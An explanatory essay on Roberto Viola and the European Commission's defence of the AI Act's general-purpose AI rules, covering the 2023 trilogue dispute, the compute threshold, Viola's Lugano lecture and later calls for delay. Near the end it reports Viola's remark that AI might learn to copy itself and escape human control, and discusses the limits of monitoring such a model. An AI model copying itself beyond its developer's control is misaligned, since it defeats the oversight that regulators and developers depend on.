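# Roberto Viola and the European Commission's defence of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

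## The 2023 dispute over general-purpose AI and the compromise that ended it

Roberto Viola, an Italian engineer and former communications regulator, has led the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT) since 2015. DG CNECT is responsible for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, and houses the AI Office, which supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. In November 2023 the Act nearly failed because of a dispute over whether it should impose any duties on the companies that provide such models. Viola then publicly defended the resulting rules and later commented on calls to delay parts of the Act.

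Before Brussels, Viola spent fourteen years at the European Space Agency and thirteen at AGCOM, Italy's media and communications regulator, the last seven as its secretary-general, according to Techritory's *Roberto Viola*, a conference biography. He holds a doctorate in electronic engineering and joined the Commission in 2012 as deputy head of the same department. He also chaired the European Regulatory Group, a body of telecoms regulators, in 2007, according to the European Commission's *Roberto Viola* (2025). Telecoms regulators routinely impose extra duties on the most powerful firms.

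A director-general is a permanent official, while commissioners are politicians who decide the Commission's position together and answer for it to the European Parliament. In 2023 the commissioner in charge of the AI Act was Thierry Breton. In a trilogue, Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) settle the text of a law in closed negotiations, with the Commission taking part but not voting. The Commission has some leverage because the Council needs unanimity to adopt changes that the Commission opposes, and because Commission officials draft much of the compromise wording. A director-general runs that drafting and can speak for the Commission in the negotiations, but only the commissioners can commit it to a new policy or withdraw its proposal.

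### From uses to models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It would have banned a few, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as certain tools for hiring or policing, and required little more than disclosure for some others. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the final deal, the Commission expected high-risk uses to make up 5 to 15 per cent of all applications. A company that supplied a model for someone else's product would have had to cooperate with that product's maker and do little else. This made sense for models that did one narrow job, such as classifying images, but less sense for a model that thousands of firms might put to uses its developer had never considered.

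Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how the member states changed their minds more than once about such models. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless someone sold or used it for a purpose that the Act covered. France, which held the chair next, instead proposed duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses. Mistral AI, the Paris start-up that France later wanted to shield, did not yet exist. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022, adopted days after ChatGPT came out, kept the French idea and left the details for later.

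Parliament was slower, and so had time to react to ChatGPT. On 14 June 2023 it adopted a text with a new Article 28b for "foundation models", the term most documents used that year for general-purpose AI models. Developers of every such model, whatever its size or eventual use, would have to identify and reduce foreseeable harm to people's health, safety and basic rights, the environment and democratic institutions, with help from independent experts. More than 150 executives signed an open letter against the draft that month. One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then owned part of Mistral and advised it.

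At the trilogue of 24 October, the two sides seemed to have agreed on a compromise, a tiered approach with basic duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. People familiar with the talks told Gulf News that the aim was to address concerns about the most powerful models without overburdening start-ups, and that nobody had yet drafted the agreement. Accounts differ on whose idea it was. A Parliament official quoted in TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* credited the Commission, while Mangin, in *AI Act’, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, attributed it to the Spanish government, which held the Council presidency. Both can be true, because a presidency often proposes what Commission officials have suggested. If the Parliament official was right, the Commission was defending its own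 design in the following weeks while also acting as the "honest broker" between Parliament and the Council.

Spain circulated a draft on 5 November that would require all developers to document what their models could and could not do and to show that they complied with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. The Council and Parliament disagreed about how to decide which models were the most powerful. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament wanted them in the Act itself.

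### The breakdown of 10 November

Then France and Germany, with Italy's support, turned against any binding rules for foundation models. On Friday 10 November Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kohn and van Neerven place the breakdown a day earlier, in a Council working party. Parliament has no seat in those working parties, so they have probably confused the meeting where governments objected with the one that Parliament's negotiators left. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss, said in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that when he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%".

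The pessimism came from the Council's voting rules. The Council approves such a law by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have nearly half that population and could block the Act with the support of any fourth country. Table.Media judged that statutory rules on foundation models could not win a majority. Negotiators also had little time. Spain's presidency ended in December, and with European elections due in June 2024, they had until about February to agree on a text.

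### The three governments' case

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a two-page "non-paper", an informal position document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The paper opens by endorsing the Act as a whole, but argues mainly that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems", not in the technology. The same model can summarise a novel or screen job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. On this view, rules for models would abandon the risk-based logic that had justified the Act since 2021.

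The governments also objected to writing "un-tested norms" into law. They proposed instead "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", building on principles that the G7 countries were drawing up in the Hiroshima process. The mandatory part was that each developer would have to publish a model card, a standard information sheet on the model's capabilities and limits. The card might cover the number of parameters, the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, companies could report one another's breaches to it, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

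No penalties would apply at first. If, after an observation period, developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct themselves, the EU could introduce sanctions following an impact assessment. The three governments explicitly opposed two tiers.

They had a point about untested norms. In late 2023 there were no settled methods for measuring whether a model was dangerous, and a law that demanded such measurements risked locking in a bad method. The proposal was much weaker on the needs of companies that build on other companies' models. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model must meet the Act's high-risk requirements, which takes facts about the model that only the developer has. Model cards were supposed to supply those facts, but for years a developer who published a thin one would have faced nothing worse than bad publicity. Some harms also occur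 before any application exists. A report by the AI Now Institute, an American research group, which more than 50 experts and institutions had signed, gave the example of developers who violate people's privacy while collecting training data.

The proposal met with hostility in Parliament. One official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Even Voss, a conservative who was not hostile to business, said Parliament could not accept the proposal.

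### What companies objected to

Two European developers were closest to the governments' position. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, told TIME that regulation should target "applications, not infrastructure", and that this was the only way to stop large American firms from shaping the rules to suit themselves. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had said in October that foundational technology needed no regulation at all. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, spoke at the same event and worried that very large companies could comply with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled.

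This argument against tiers is odd, since the heavier tier was not meant to apply to smaller developers. It holds only if a European start-up expects to build models big enough to fall into that tier, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha hoped to do.

On 23 November, trade associations from across Europe backed the move to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023). They argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" or "high-impact". They also warned that a company with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for one AI-enabled product. That figure is of little use in judging the tiers, however, because it concerns firms that sell products containing AI, while the disputed duties fell on the developers of the underlying models.

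The most detailed objection to multi-tier rules came from an October paper by Google, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, which was still under discussion when the talks broke down. Google argued that the amount of computation used in training is a poor guide to risk. If two developers use the same amount, but one screens its data carefully and tests its model repeatedly while the other does neither, their models will not be equally safe. More computation tends to produce a more capable model only if the design, training method and data stay the same, and in practice they change constantly. Google thought the number of users was no better a guide, since a model with few users can do great harm if those users make decisions in critical sectors.

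If there had to be a second tier, Google wanted lawmakers to define it by testing what a model can do, much as crash tests rate cars. The paper concedes that such tests were "not commonly established or defined". Google was therefore asking lawmakers to replace training computation, a crude but existing measure, with a better one that did not yet exist. Developers can estimate training computation before a model is finished, which largely explains why lawmakers kept it.

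### The Commission's text and the December deal

The Commission answered within a day, circulating a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened their requirements. The new text dropped the term "foundation model" and distinguished general-purpose AI models from general-purpose AI systems, the finished products built on them, as the three governments had asked. Every model would need model cards as technical documentation. The most powerful would face additional monitoring, with codes of practice to spell out the details. Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions. Neither they nor TIME name an official behind the draft. Viola's department was responsible for the file, but how much of the text was his own work is unknown.

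Negotiators discussed it on 21 November, and it became the basis for the remaining talks. Three days later, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), Parliament's side said it could accept codes of practice if they came on top of binding transparency rules for all foundation models, and if small firms, civil society and academics helped to write them.

By 28 November the presidency had a full set of draft articles to put to the member states, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A model would fall into the upper tier if its training took more than 10^26 operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The presidency also asked governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale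 risks that come with the most capable models.

The final trilogue opened on 6 December. General-purpose AI had nearly caused the Act to fail a month earlier, but it was now the easier part. Negotiators had provisional terms on it by early Thursday, 7 December, and then spent most of their remaining time on police use of AI, as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reported. They closed the deal late on 8 December, and the Council announced it on the 9th. Breton (2023), in *The European AI Act is here!*, counted 37 hours of talks and said that the new AI Office would sit "in my services", which in practice meant Viola's department.

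### What the rules require

The agreed system starts with duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested it;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to comply with the Act themselves;
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law;
- publish a detailed summary of the content used for training.

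Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The presidency's November draft had required evaluation of all general-purpose models. The final deal limited that duty to models with systemic risk, a substantial relief for smaller developers.

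Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If anyone may freely use, change and share a model, and its parameters are public, the provider can skip the technical documentation and the information for downstream firms. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Act states these duties in general terms, and codes of practice set out concrete steps that providers can follow to show compliance until formal European standards exist. Signing a code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

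The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, with advice from a panel of independent scientists, while national authorities enforce the rules for most AI products. Under Article 101 of the adopted Act, the Commission can fine a provider of such a model up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

A threshold for training computation separates the tiers. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Proposals in the trilogue had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, and the final figure is a tenth of what the presidency had put forward in late November.

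For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The Commission's later guidance includes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the Commission's total as 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches the formula.

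Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. A model with 300 billion parameters and the same data would take 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. The smaller model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. Both models would have been well below the November draft's figure of 10^26. In late 2024 the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros, and said that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

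A model above the computation threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no such risk. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), those arguments must rest on the model's actual capabilities. If the Commission is not persuaded, the heavier duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable, taking into account factors such as its number of users and the size of its training data.

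This partly meets Google's objection. The AI Office uses computation to decide which models to look at first, and evidence about capabilities can override that measure. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of less computation, and *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicted that the threshold would "decay over time" for that reason. The deal therefore lets the Commission change the threshold without reopening the Act.

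### What the three governments got

France, Germany and Italy got many of the mechanisms they had asked for. The documentation duties resemble model cards, codes became the main route to compliance, European standards are to follow, and a central body oversees the system. But the three governments lost on the principle, since the duties are law, there are two tiers, and the Commission can fine a company for a first breach. They did get something close to their observation period, because the duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Act as adopted held back the power to fine model providers for another year. That grace period ended on a fixed date, whereas the non-paper would have made sanctions depend on repeated breaches and a fresh impact assessment.

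The agreement still needed the member states' approval, and in January 2024 France and Germany were still pressing for looser rules on the most powerful models. Germany gave way on 30 January, after the liberal FDP, a party in its governing coalition, dropped its objections. France followed once it had secured a regular update of the systemic-risk threshold and a mention of business secrecy in the part of the text on copyright, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard," the French economy ministry said. Italy and Austria had doubts too, and Austria circulated a statement of its concerns about data protection. On 2 February the member states' ambassadors approved the agreement unanimously. The definition of a model with systemic risk had not changed since December.

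## How Viola argued for the rules around the December 2023 deal

### The 2021 argument

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Viola defended it in an article for the Italian site Agendadigitale.eu, written with Lucilla Sioli, then the DG CNECT director responsible for AI. In *European Commission*, Sioli and Viola (2021) argued that the law's strength lay in how it would fit with Europe's existing rules. France, Germany and Italy could have used this argument against him two and a half years later.

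EU product-safety law sets detailed technical rules for some products, such as cars and aircraft. For others, such as medical devices, it sets essential principles, which manufacturers meet through standards or their own technical solutions. The AI Act would apply directly where AI was essential to the safety of products regulated like medical devices. For cars and aircraft, it would apply only after the Commission had revised the rules for those sectors. Sioli and Viola wrote that working this out had taken several months.

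The scheme assumes a product with a known purpose. Sioli and Viola also measured the law's reach in applications. They said that fewer than 10 per cent of those then existing would face requirements, and that there would be only five requirements. They did not discuss models apart from the products that contain them. The non-paper's line that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", quoted in Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*, fairly describes what Viola had defended in 2021.

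He and Sioli also thought the law "would not easily become old". They compared it to a slow-release medicine, with general principles first and details to follow through standards. Kai Zenner, the parliamentary adviser, disagreed. He told a conference in Porto that the proposal was "already outdated" when it came out because the Commission had not really been thinking about foundation models (TechInformed, 2024). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) likewise write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators.

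Zenner was right that the structure of the 2021 proposal had no real place for general-purpose AI models. The slow-release idea proved more accurate, since the December deal also relies on codes and standards to supply the details of general duties.

By late 2023, then, Viola needed a reason to regulate models that he had not given in 2021. He is not known to have commented publicly on the November deadlock. His closest known remarks come from a lecture in Lugano, Switzerland, on 18 December 2023, ten days after negotiators closed the deal.

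### The Lugano lecture

It was a friendly occasion. Fondazione Möbius (2023), a Swiss foundation for digital culture, had announced in September that it would give Viola a prize for the EU's pioneering role in regulating new technologies. Its listed jury included the journalist Luca De Biase, who wrote a book with Viola, *La legge dell'intelligenza artificiale*, that explains the Act's principles and aims to general readers.

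Viola answered eight questions that the foundation had sent him beforehand, then took more from the audience. None of the eight was about foundation models. He does not name France, Germany or Italy in either published account of the evening, so he may not have had their objections in mind when he made the arguments that answer them.

Both accounts paraphrase him in Italian. Fondazione Möbius, the organiser, published a summary, *Come regolamentare l’intelligenza artificiale (IA) a beneficio della società* (2023), and also posted the audio. laRegione's *Intelligenza artificiale all’europea* (2023) is a newspaper report whose writer adds his own opinions and doesn't always mark them clearly.

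The two accounts sometimes differ. In the organiser's summary, Viola recalled that motor vehicles doing 20 or 25 km/h in the 1920s had seemed frighteningly fast and needed new laws. In the newspaper, he was talking about trains and people's fear that such speeds would damage their health. Trains are more plausible, because cars in the 1920s went much faster than that. The summary also has Viola explaining that EU laws need the agreement of Parliament and the Commission. This leaves out the Council, a mistake that a director-general is very unlikely to have made ten days after a trilogue. The words attributed to him in either account may not be exactly what he said.

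### Trust and profit

According to laRegione, Viola said the Act was meant to get people to accept AI. He argued that people understandably distrust a new technology, that some AI systems are risky, and that rules can build trust. He and Sioli had made a commercial version of this argument in 2021, when they wrote that trust would increase demand and that start-ups following the rules would gain an advantage abroad.

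ChatGPT became popular with European consumers before any AI law applied there, which is awkward for this view. Hospitals and banks might still wait for regulation, because they have to answer for the harm a bad system does. In their November statement, the trade associations led by DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that only 8 per cent of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75 per cent by 2030. They wanted lighter rules, but Viola could have read the same figure as a sign that companies did not trust AI. The figure supports neither side without evidence of why the other 92 per cent did not use it.

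Even if rules create trust, they may not need to bind the developers of models. The three governments accepted the Act's rules on uses, which are the ones a patient or job applicant is likely to notice.

Asked about the main obstacles to good regulation, Viola named the push towards mass use of AI and the pursuit of profit alone. He said the internet was supposed to be free and democratic until, in the newspaper's version, "clever kids from California" decided to make money from it. He argued that people are drawn to strange and gripping things, so algorithms built for profit promote them and fake news spreads. Public regulation, he said, had to counter this. Viola put more weight on restraining companies than Breton, who had called the Act "a launchpad for EU startups" on the night of the deal.

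This is a good argument against mandatory self-regulation, which would have relied on a company that stood to gain from an early release to write an honest model card. But the example also supports the three governments' position. The harm Viola described came from social networks, which are applications, and not from the technical network they run on. Someone could accept his whole story and conclude that the EU should regulate social networks but not the infrastructure, which is close to what Mistral's chief executive was saying about AI.

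A public counterweight also has to keep some distance from the companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 86 per cent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, compared with 66 per cent for members of Parliament. This suggests that officials heard far more from corporate interests than from others. But a count of meetings does not measure influence, and the Commission kept the tiers that several large companies disliked.

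Viola's view of the United States is harder to reconcile with binding rules. He placed it ahead of other countries because the White House had persuaded AI companies to sign a code, which he called very different from laissez-faire. But the American commitments were voluntary, and France, Germany and Italy had proposed something similar for Europe, plus a compulsory model card. Viola did not explain, in either account, why a signed code was a serious intervention in the United States but not enough for the EU. He could have replied that the White House cannot pass laws by itself, whereas the EU had one almost finished.

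### Risks that come with the model

The part of the lecture most relevant to the November dispute was Viola's answer about what should happen next. He said that, for the first time in history, machines seem able to outdo their creator. He warned that AI can give false answers, such as made-up websites, can be a channel for malicious software, and might teach people to make biological weapons. He said regulators therefore had to deal with the accuracy of answers and also recognise when the use of AI creates real danger.

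The biological weapons example is the best reply to the claim that risk lies only in applications. Someone who wants to make such a weapon may get enough help from a capable general chatbot, without using any product on the Act's high-risk list, such as a hiring tool or a medical device. There may be no other company between the developer and the user on which the law could place a duty, and the user is very unlikely to comply with one. The developer, however, can test the model before release, keep dangerous material out of its training data and train it to refuse certain requests. A defender of the non-paper could point out that criminal law already forbids making these weapons, but that law does not require a developer to check whether a model makes the crime easier.

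False answers are a weaker example because their danger depends on the use, as the three governments said. An invented fact can do a lot of harm in a diagnosis but none in a novel. The deal also does little about accuracy. Hacker (2023), a law professor who assessed it the next day, described the minimum standards for all models as covering transparency and copyright. The evaluations required of the most powerful models cover large-scale dangers, not everyday mistakes.

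Malware could be a problem with the model or with a product built on it. A model's developer is in a good position to stop it from writing malicious code on request, but if a product sends users to infected files, the product's maker may be better placed to act. The organiser's summary mentions AI as a route for downloading malware, which sounds more like a problem with the product.

Neither account reports any evidence from Viola about how likely these harms were, which left the complaint about "un-tested norms" unanswered. He gave a reason to examine models before anyone builds a product on them, but no way to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Neither account mentions the threshold of 10^25 operations, which the deal used as a rough way to make that distinction.

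### What developers must disclose

An audience member asked about the lack of transparency over data. Viola replied that the Act would make it possible to know which texts an AI system had learned from and where the data came from. He said that firms using AI for medical or legal work needed this information, as did copyright holders who wanted to enforce their rights. laRegione compared the requirement to a list of ingredients that lets someone with an allergy check for danger, without the developer having to publish the whole recipe.

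The phrase "which texts" overstated what developers must disclose, which Bird & Bird's *Political agreement on the AI Act* calls "summaries of the training datasets". A summary can list a huge collection of books without showing a novelist whether hers is in it. The ingredients comparison is more accurate about how much developers must reveal, but it overstates how useful the list is. People with a nut allergy know what to look for, whereas a firm building a tool for lawyers learns rather little about a model's mistakes from knowing that its training data included court rulings. The separate duty to explain the model's abilities and limits should help that firm more.

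Viola also expected disclosure to help what he called "the economy of prompts". Smartphones had created a market for people who write apps, and he thought generative AI might create one for people who write prompts, the instructions that guide a model's output. Prompt writers would do better work if they knew how developers had trained the models. The comparison with apps is doubtful, because anyone who sees a prompt can copy it and a new version of the model can make it useless.

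The broader point about other firms is stronger and is probably Viola's best answer to the industry's complaints. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for European companies that could lead in innovation "also using foundation models". Many more companies use such models than develop them, and the users benefit when developers have to share information. Even if this duty costs Mistral some money, it may save money for hundreds of firms that build on its models. But developers risk giving away trade secrets.

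### The size of the European market

Viola expected foreign companies to comply because Europe is too big a market to give up. He gave the example of Spain, which had failed when it tried on its own to make search engines pay newspapers for their content. He said the EU succeeded once it took up the matter. He also pointed to European data protection rules, which had become a worldwide standard, and hoped the same would happen with AI.

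The Spanish case supports his argument fairly well. Google closed its News service in Spain in 2014 instead of paying, and reopened it in 2022 after Spain had adopted the EU's newer copyright rules. The argument also explains why threats to leave the whole EU tend not to last. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took this back within days.

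A large market makes companies unlikely to leave for good, but they can still launch some products there months later than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while the Irish data protection authority asked questions about privacy.

The argument also doesn't apply to European developers, who were the three governments' main concern. Mistral was never going to leave Europe. The size of the market gives the EU power over OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether the rules are too expensive for Mistral. An American company can spread the cost of compliance over customers around the world, while a young European one sells largely at home and has fewer sales to cover it.

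Viola said that companies producing in Europe must follow European rules, and that protesting made no sense because everyone recognises this principle. He told his Swiss hosts that their products would have to conform too. His argument holds for a law in force, but the companies and governments that objected in November were arguing about what a draft should contain. Even on the day of the lecture, the member states had not yet approved the final text.

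When a listener asked about business opportunities, Viola said that productivity in Europe was falling and that the Commission had asked Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, to study the problem. He conceded that Europe's stricter rules on finance and data were partly a burden that made quick solutions difficult, and said Europe might need a compromise between solid rules and a sustainable economy. AI might help reverse the decline in productivity, he said. He later said that banning AI would probably be suicide and that schools should teach people how to use it. When asked which sectors most needed regulation, he picked medicine and then talked mainly about how much AI could improve it.

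In January 2024, Viola gave a talk about regulating AI at a technology conference in Munich. DLD (2024) published the talk as a video without a written summary. According to DLD (2024), Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha discussed the subject in a separate session with a Google executive and a member of the European Parliament.

In February Viola spoke at a Brussels conference held by DIGITALEUROPE, the association behind the November statement. *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules* (Greenacre, 2024) reports him saying that the new AI Office would both supervise companies and support innovation, because one had "to always look at the two sides of the coin". He said start-ups were already using the EU's supercomputers, and he wanted large companies to use them too.

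This comes closer to answering Mistral and Aleph Alpha than anything in the Lugano accounts, since computing power is one of the largest costs of developing a model. But it does not pay for lawyers or safety tests. A start-up may even face those costs sooner, because using public computers to train a bigger model moves it closer to the threshold for the heavier duties.

### Rules that AI may get past

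Viola agreed with his opponents that it was hard to set fixed rules in advance. He said in Lugano that this was because something new was happening in human history, and that Europe needed an observatory to follow it. The three governments had treated this difficulty as a reason to hold off on sanctions, whereas Viola wanted a law, along with people to monitor how the technology developed.

The last question from the audience was whether AI would outgrow the rules. Viola replied that it would certainly get past them, and that it might even learn to copy itself and escape human control. He compared this to cybersecurity. He said that protection would build on existing capacities, and that the vigilance of the community and a commission of experts would be able to intercept whatever happened.

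That is a very confident answer to a question about losing control. Cybersecurity experts do not intercept everything. They often learn of a weakness after an attacker has used it, and then repair the software. This approach works fairly well when the damage is limited and the defenders can examine the program. It is less reassuring when the threat is a biological weapon, or a model that has copied itself to computers its developer does not control.

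The experts were also not yet in place. The Commission formally created the AI Office on 24 January 2024, five weeks after the lecture. The Council of the EU (2024) estimated in a presentation that the Office needed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff, besides the scientific panel that would advise it. Viola told the February conference that the Office would work alongside the teams that enforce EU law on online platforms, and that those teams already had "plenty of experts in algorithms". National supervision was further behind. On 3 April he said governments would receive a letter the following week asking them to appoint their AI regulators, as Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission presses governments to appoint AI regulators*.

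Viola ended the Lugano lecture by warning about the European elections in June 2024, which he expected to be among the first with a large influx of AI. He noted that some people wanted AI-generated content to be recognisable; his own remedy was to get more people to vote. The deal already required providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*, but none of the Act would apply before the elections. In the meantime the Commission planned a voluntary "AI pact", in which companies would promise to follow the main rules early.

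Monitoring also requires access to the models. The Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand information from their providers. But while the Office was receiving job applications, Viola said that it faced challenges in getting developers to share their models, according to MLex's *EU's AI office taking shape but it faces challenges*.

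## Calls for delay and Viola's position from 2024 to 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The following month, Viola discussed the next Commission's priorities in a Euronews interview (Armangau, *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*). "I don't think additional AI regulation is needed," he said. He described the Act as comprehensive and said it now had to be applied, and that for the time being "the priority should be enforcing those rules that exist".

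There was almost nothing to enforce yet, because the Act's bans would apply from February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. Putting enforcement first therefore meant hiring people and finishing the documents explaining what the law required of companies. Viola had expected trouble finding skilled staff for the AI Office, but hundreds had applied, and he joked that they wanted to be on the "right side of the force". He also said that rules should be straightforward, and that the Commission should spend the next five years refining what it had built and using it to make Europe more competitive.

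He did not mention the technical standards for high-risk AI, which turned out to be the weak point. The Act requires the maker of a hiring tool, for example, to use suitable data, and a standard would explain how to check that. Without one, the company has to guess, and regulators in different countries may disagree with its guess. In London, Viola warned that the EU's AI project would "fall apart" without standards, according to MLex's *EU AI project will 'fall apart' without standards, Viola says*, and he accepted that the Commission could simplify parts of the Act after consulting industry.

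### The campaign to stop the clock

By mid-2025, both the standards and the code of practice for general-purpose models were late. The experts drafting the code were due to finish in May, according to *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), but the duties for these models would still start on 2 August. Without a code, developers would have to work out their own way to comply.

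In June, Poland, which held the Council presidency, proposed to "stop the clock" by postponing when parts of the Act would begin to apply. Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish politician who had become the commissioner in charge in December 2024, said the Commission should not rule out postponing some parts, according to IAPP's *Will the EU pause the AI Act*. Other governments also liked the idea, but in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, the IAPP expected them to disagree about how far the changes should go.

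On 3 July nearly 50 chief executives published a letter that went further, requesting a two-year "clock-stop" on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The signatories, who included the heads of ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, complained of "unclear, overlapping" regulations.

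Of those four, only Mistral mainly developed general-purpose models. Philips makes medical devices and Siemens makes industrial equipment, so the high-risk rules mattered much more to them. Delaying the model duties might even have hurt such companies by holding up information they stood to receive from the developers whose models they used.

The law also already included considerable delays. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, the same two-year delay requested in the letter. Providers of newer models had only the one-year grace period on fines.

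The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the Act set legal deadlines. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* adds that he did not rule out a later start for the voluntary code.

The Commission published the code on 10 July, about three weeks before developers' duties began on 2 August. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI all signed. Mistral did so within weeks of asking for a two-year delay. This suggests that the company thought it could meet the rules, though not necessarily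 that it had come to like them, since the duties applied whether it signed or not.

After that, the argument shifted from models to the rules for high-risk systems. In September Mario Draghi, whose report on competitiveness the Commission had adopted as a guide, said the code and the Commission's guidelines had clarified what model developers must do. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage until its drawbacks were better understood, Euronews (2025) reported.

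On 22 September Yvo Volman, a DG CNECT director responsible for data, answered questions from members of Parliament. "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," he said, according to Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. Virkkunen also said she would like to keep the original timetable. But Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that the Commission was already considering a stop-the-clock proposal for November or December. Volman's use of the word "overall" had left room for a partial delay.

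Denmark, which had taken over the Council presidency, was also pushing for a pause. Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* quotes the Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, as saying that companies lacked the standards they needed to comply, "and if they can't comply, what's the point?"

Viola is not known to have answered the chief executives' letter himself. His one dated remark from that autumn was about AI and the media. At an event in the European Parliament, which Eunews (2025) reported on 2 October, he warned that the sector needed investment as well as rules.

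### What the omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). An omnibus is a single proposal that changes several laws at once. A second proposal accompanied it and covered data protection and cybersecurity reporting.

The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules until it had confirmed that companies had enough help to comply, in the form of standards, common specifications or guidelines. In slides published by the Council of the EU, the Commission stressed that this decision would be a narrow check that could not change the Act's requirements. If the help never came, the rules would still start on final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028.

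This tied the delay to its cause, but it left companies unable to know exactly when the rules would bind them. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates and used the Commission's final deadlines. Their negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and the Council gave its final approval in late June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The old deadline for many high-risk systems was then about five weeks away.

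| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on providers of new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
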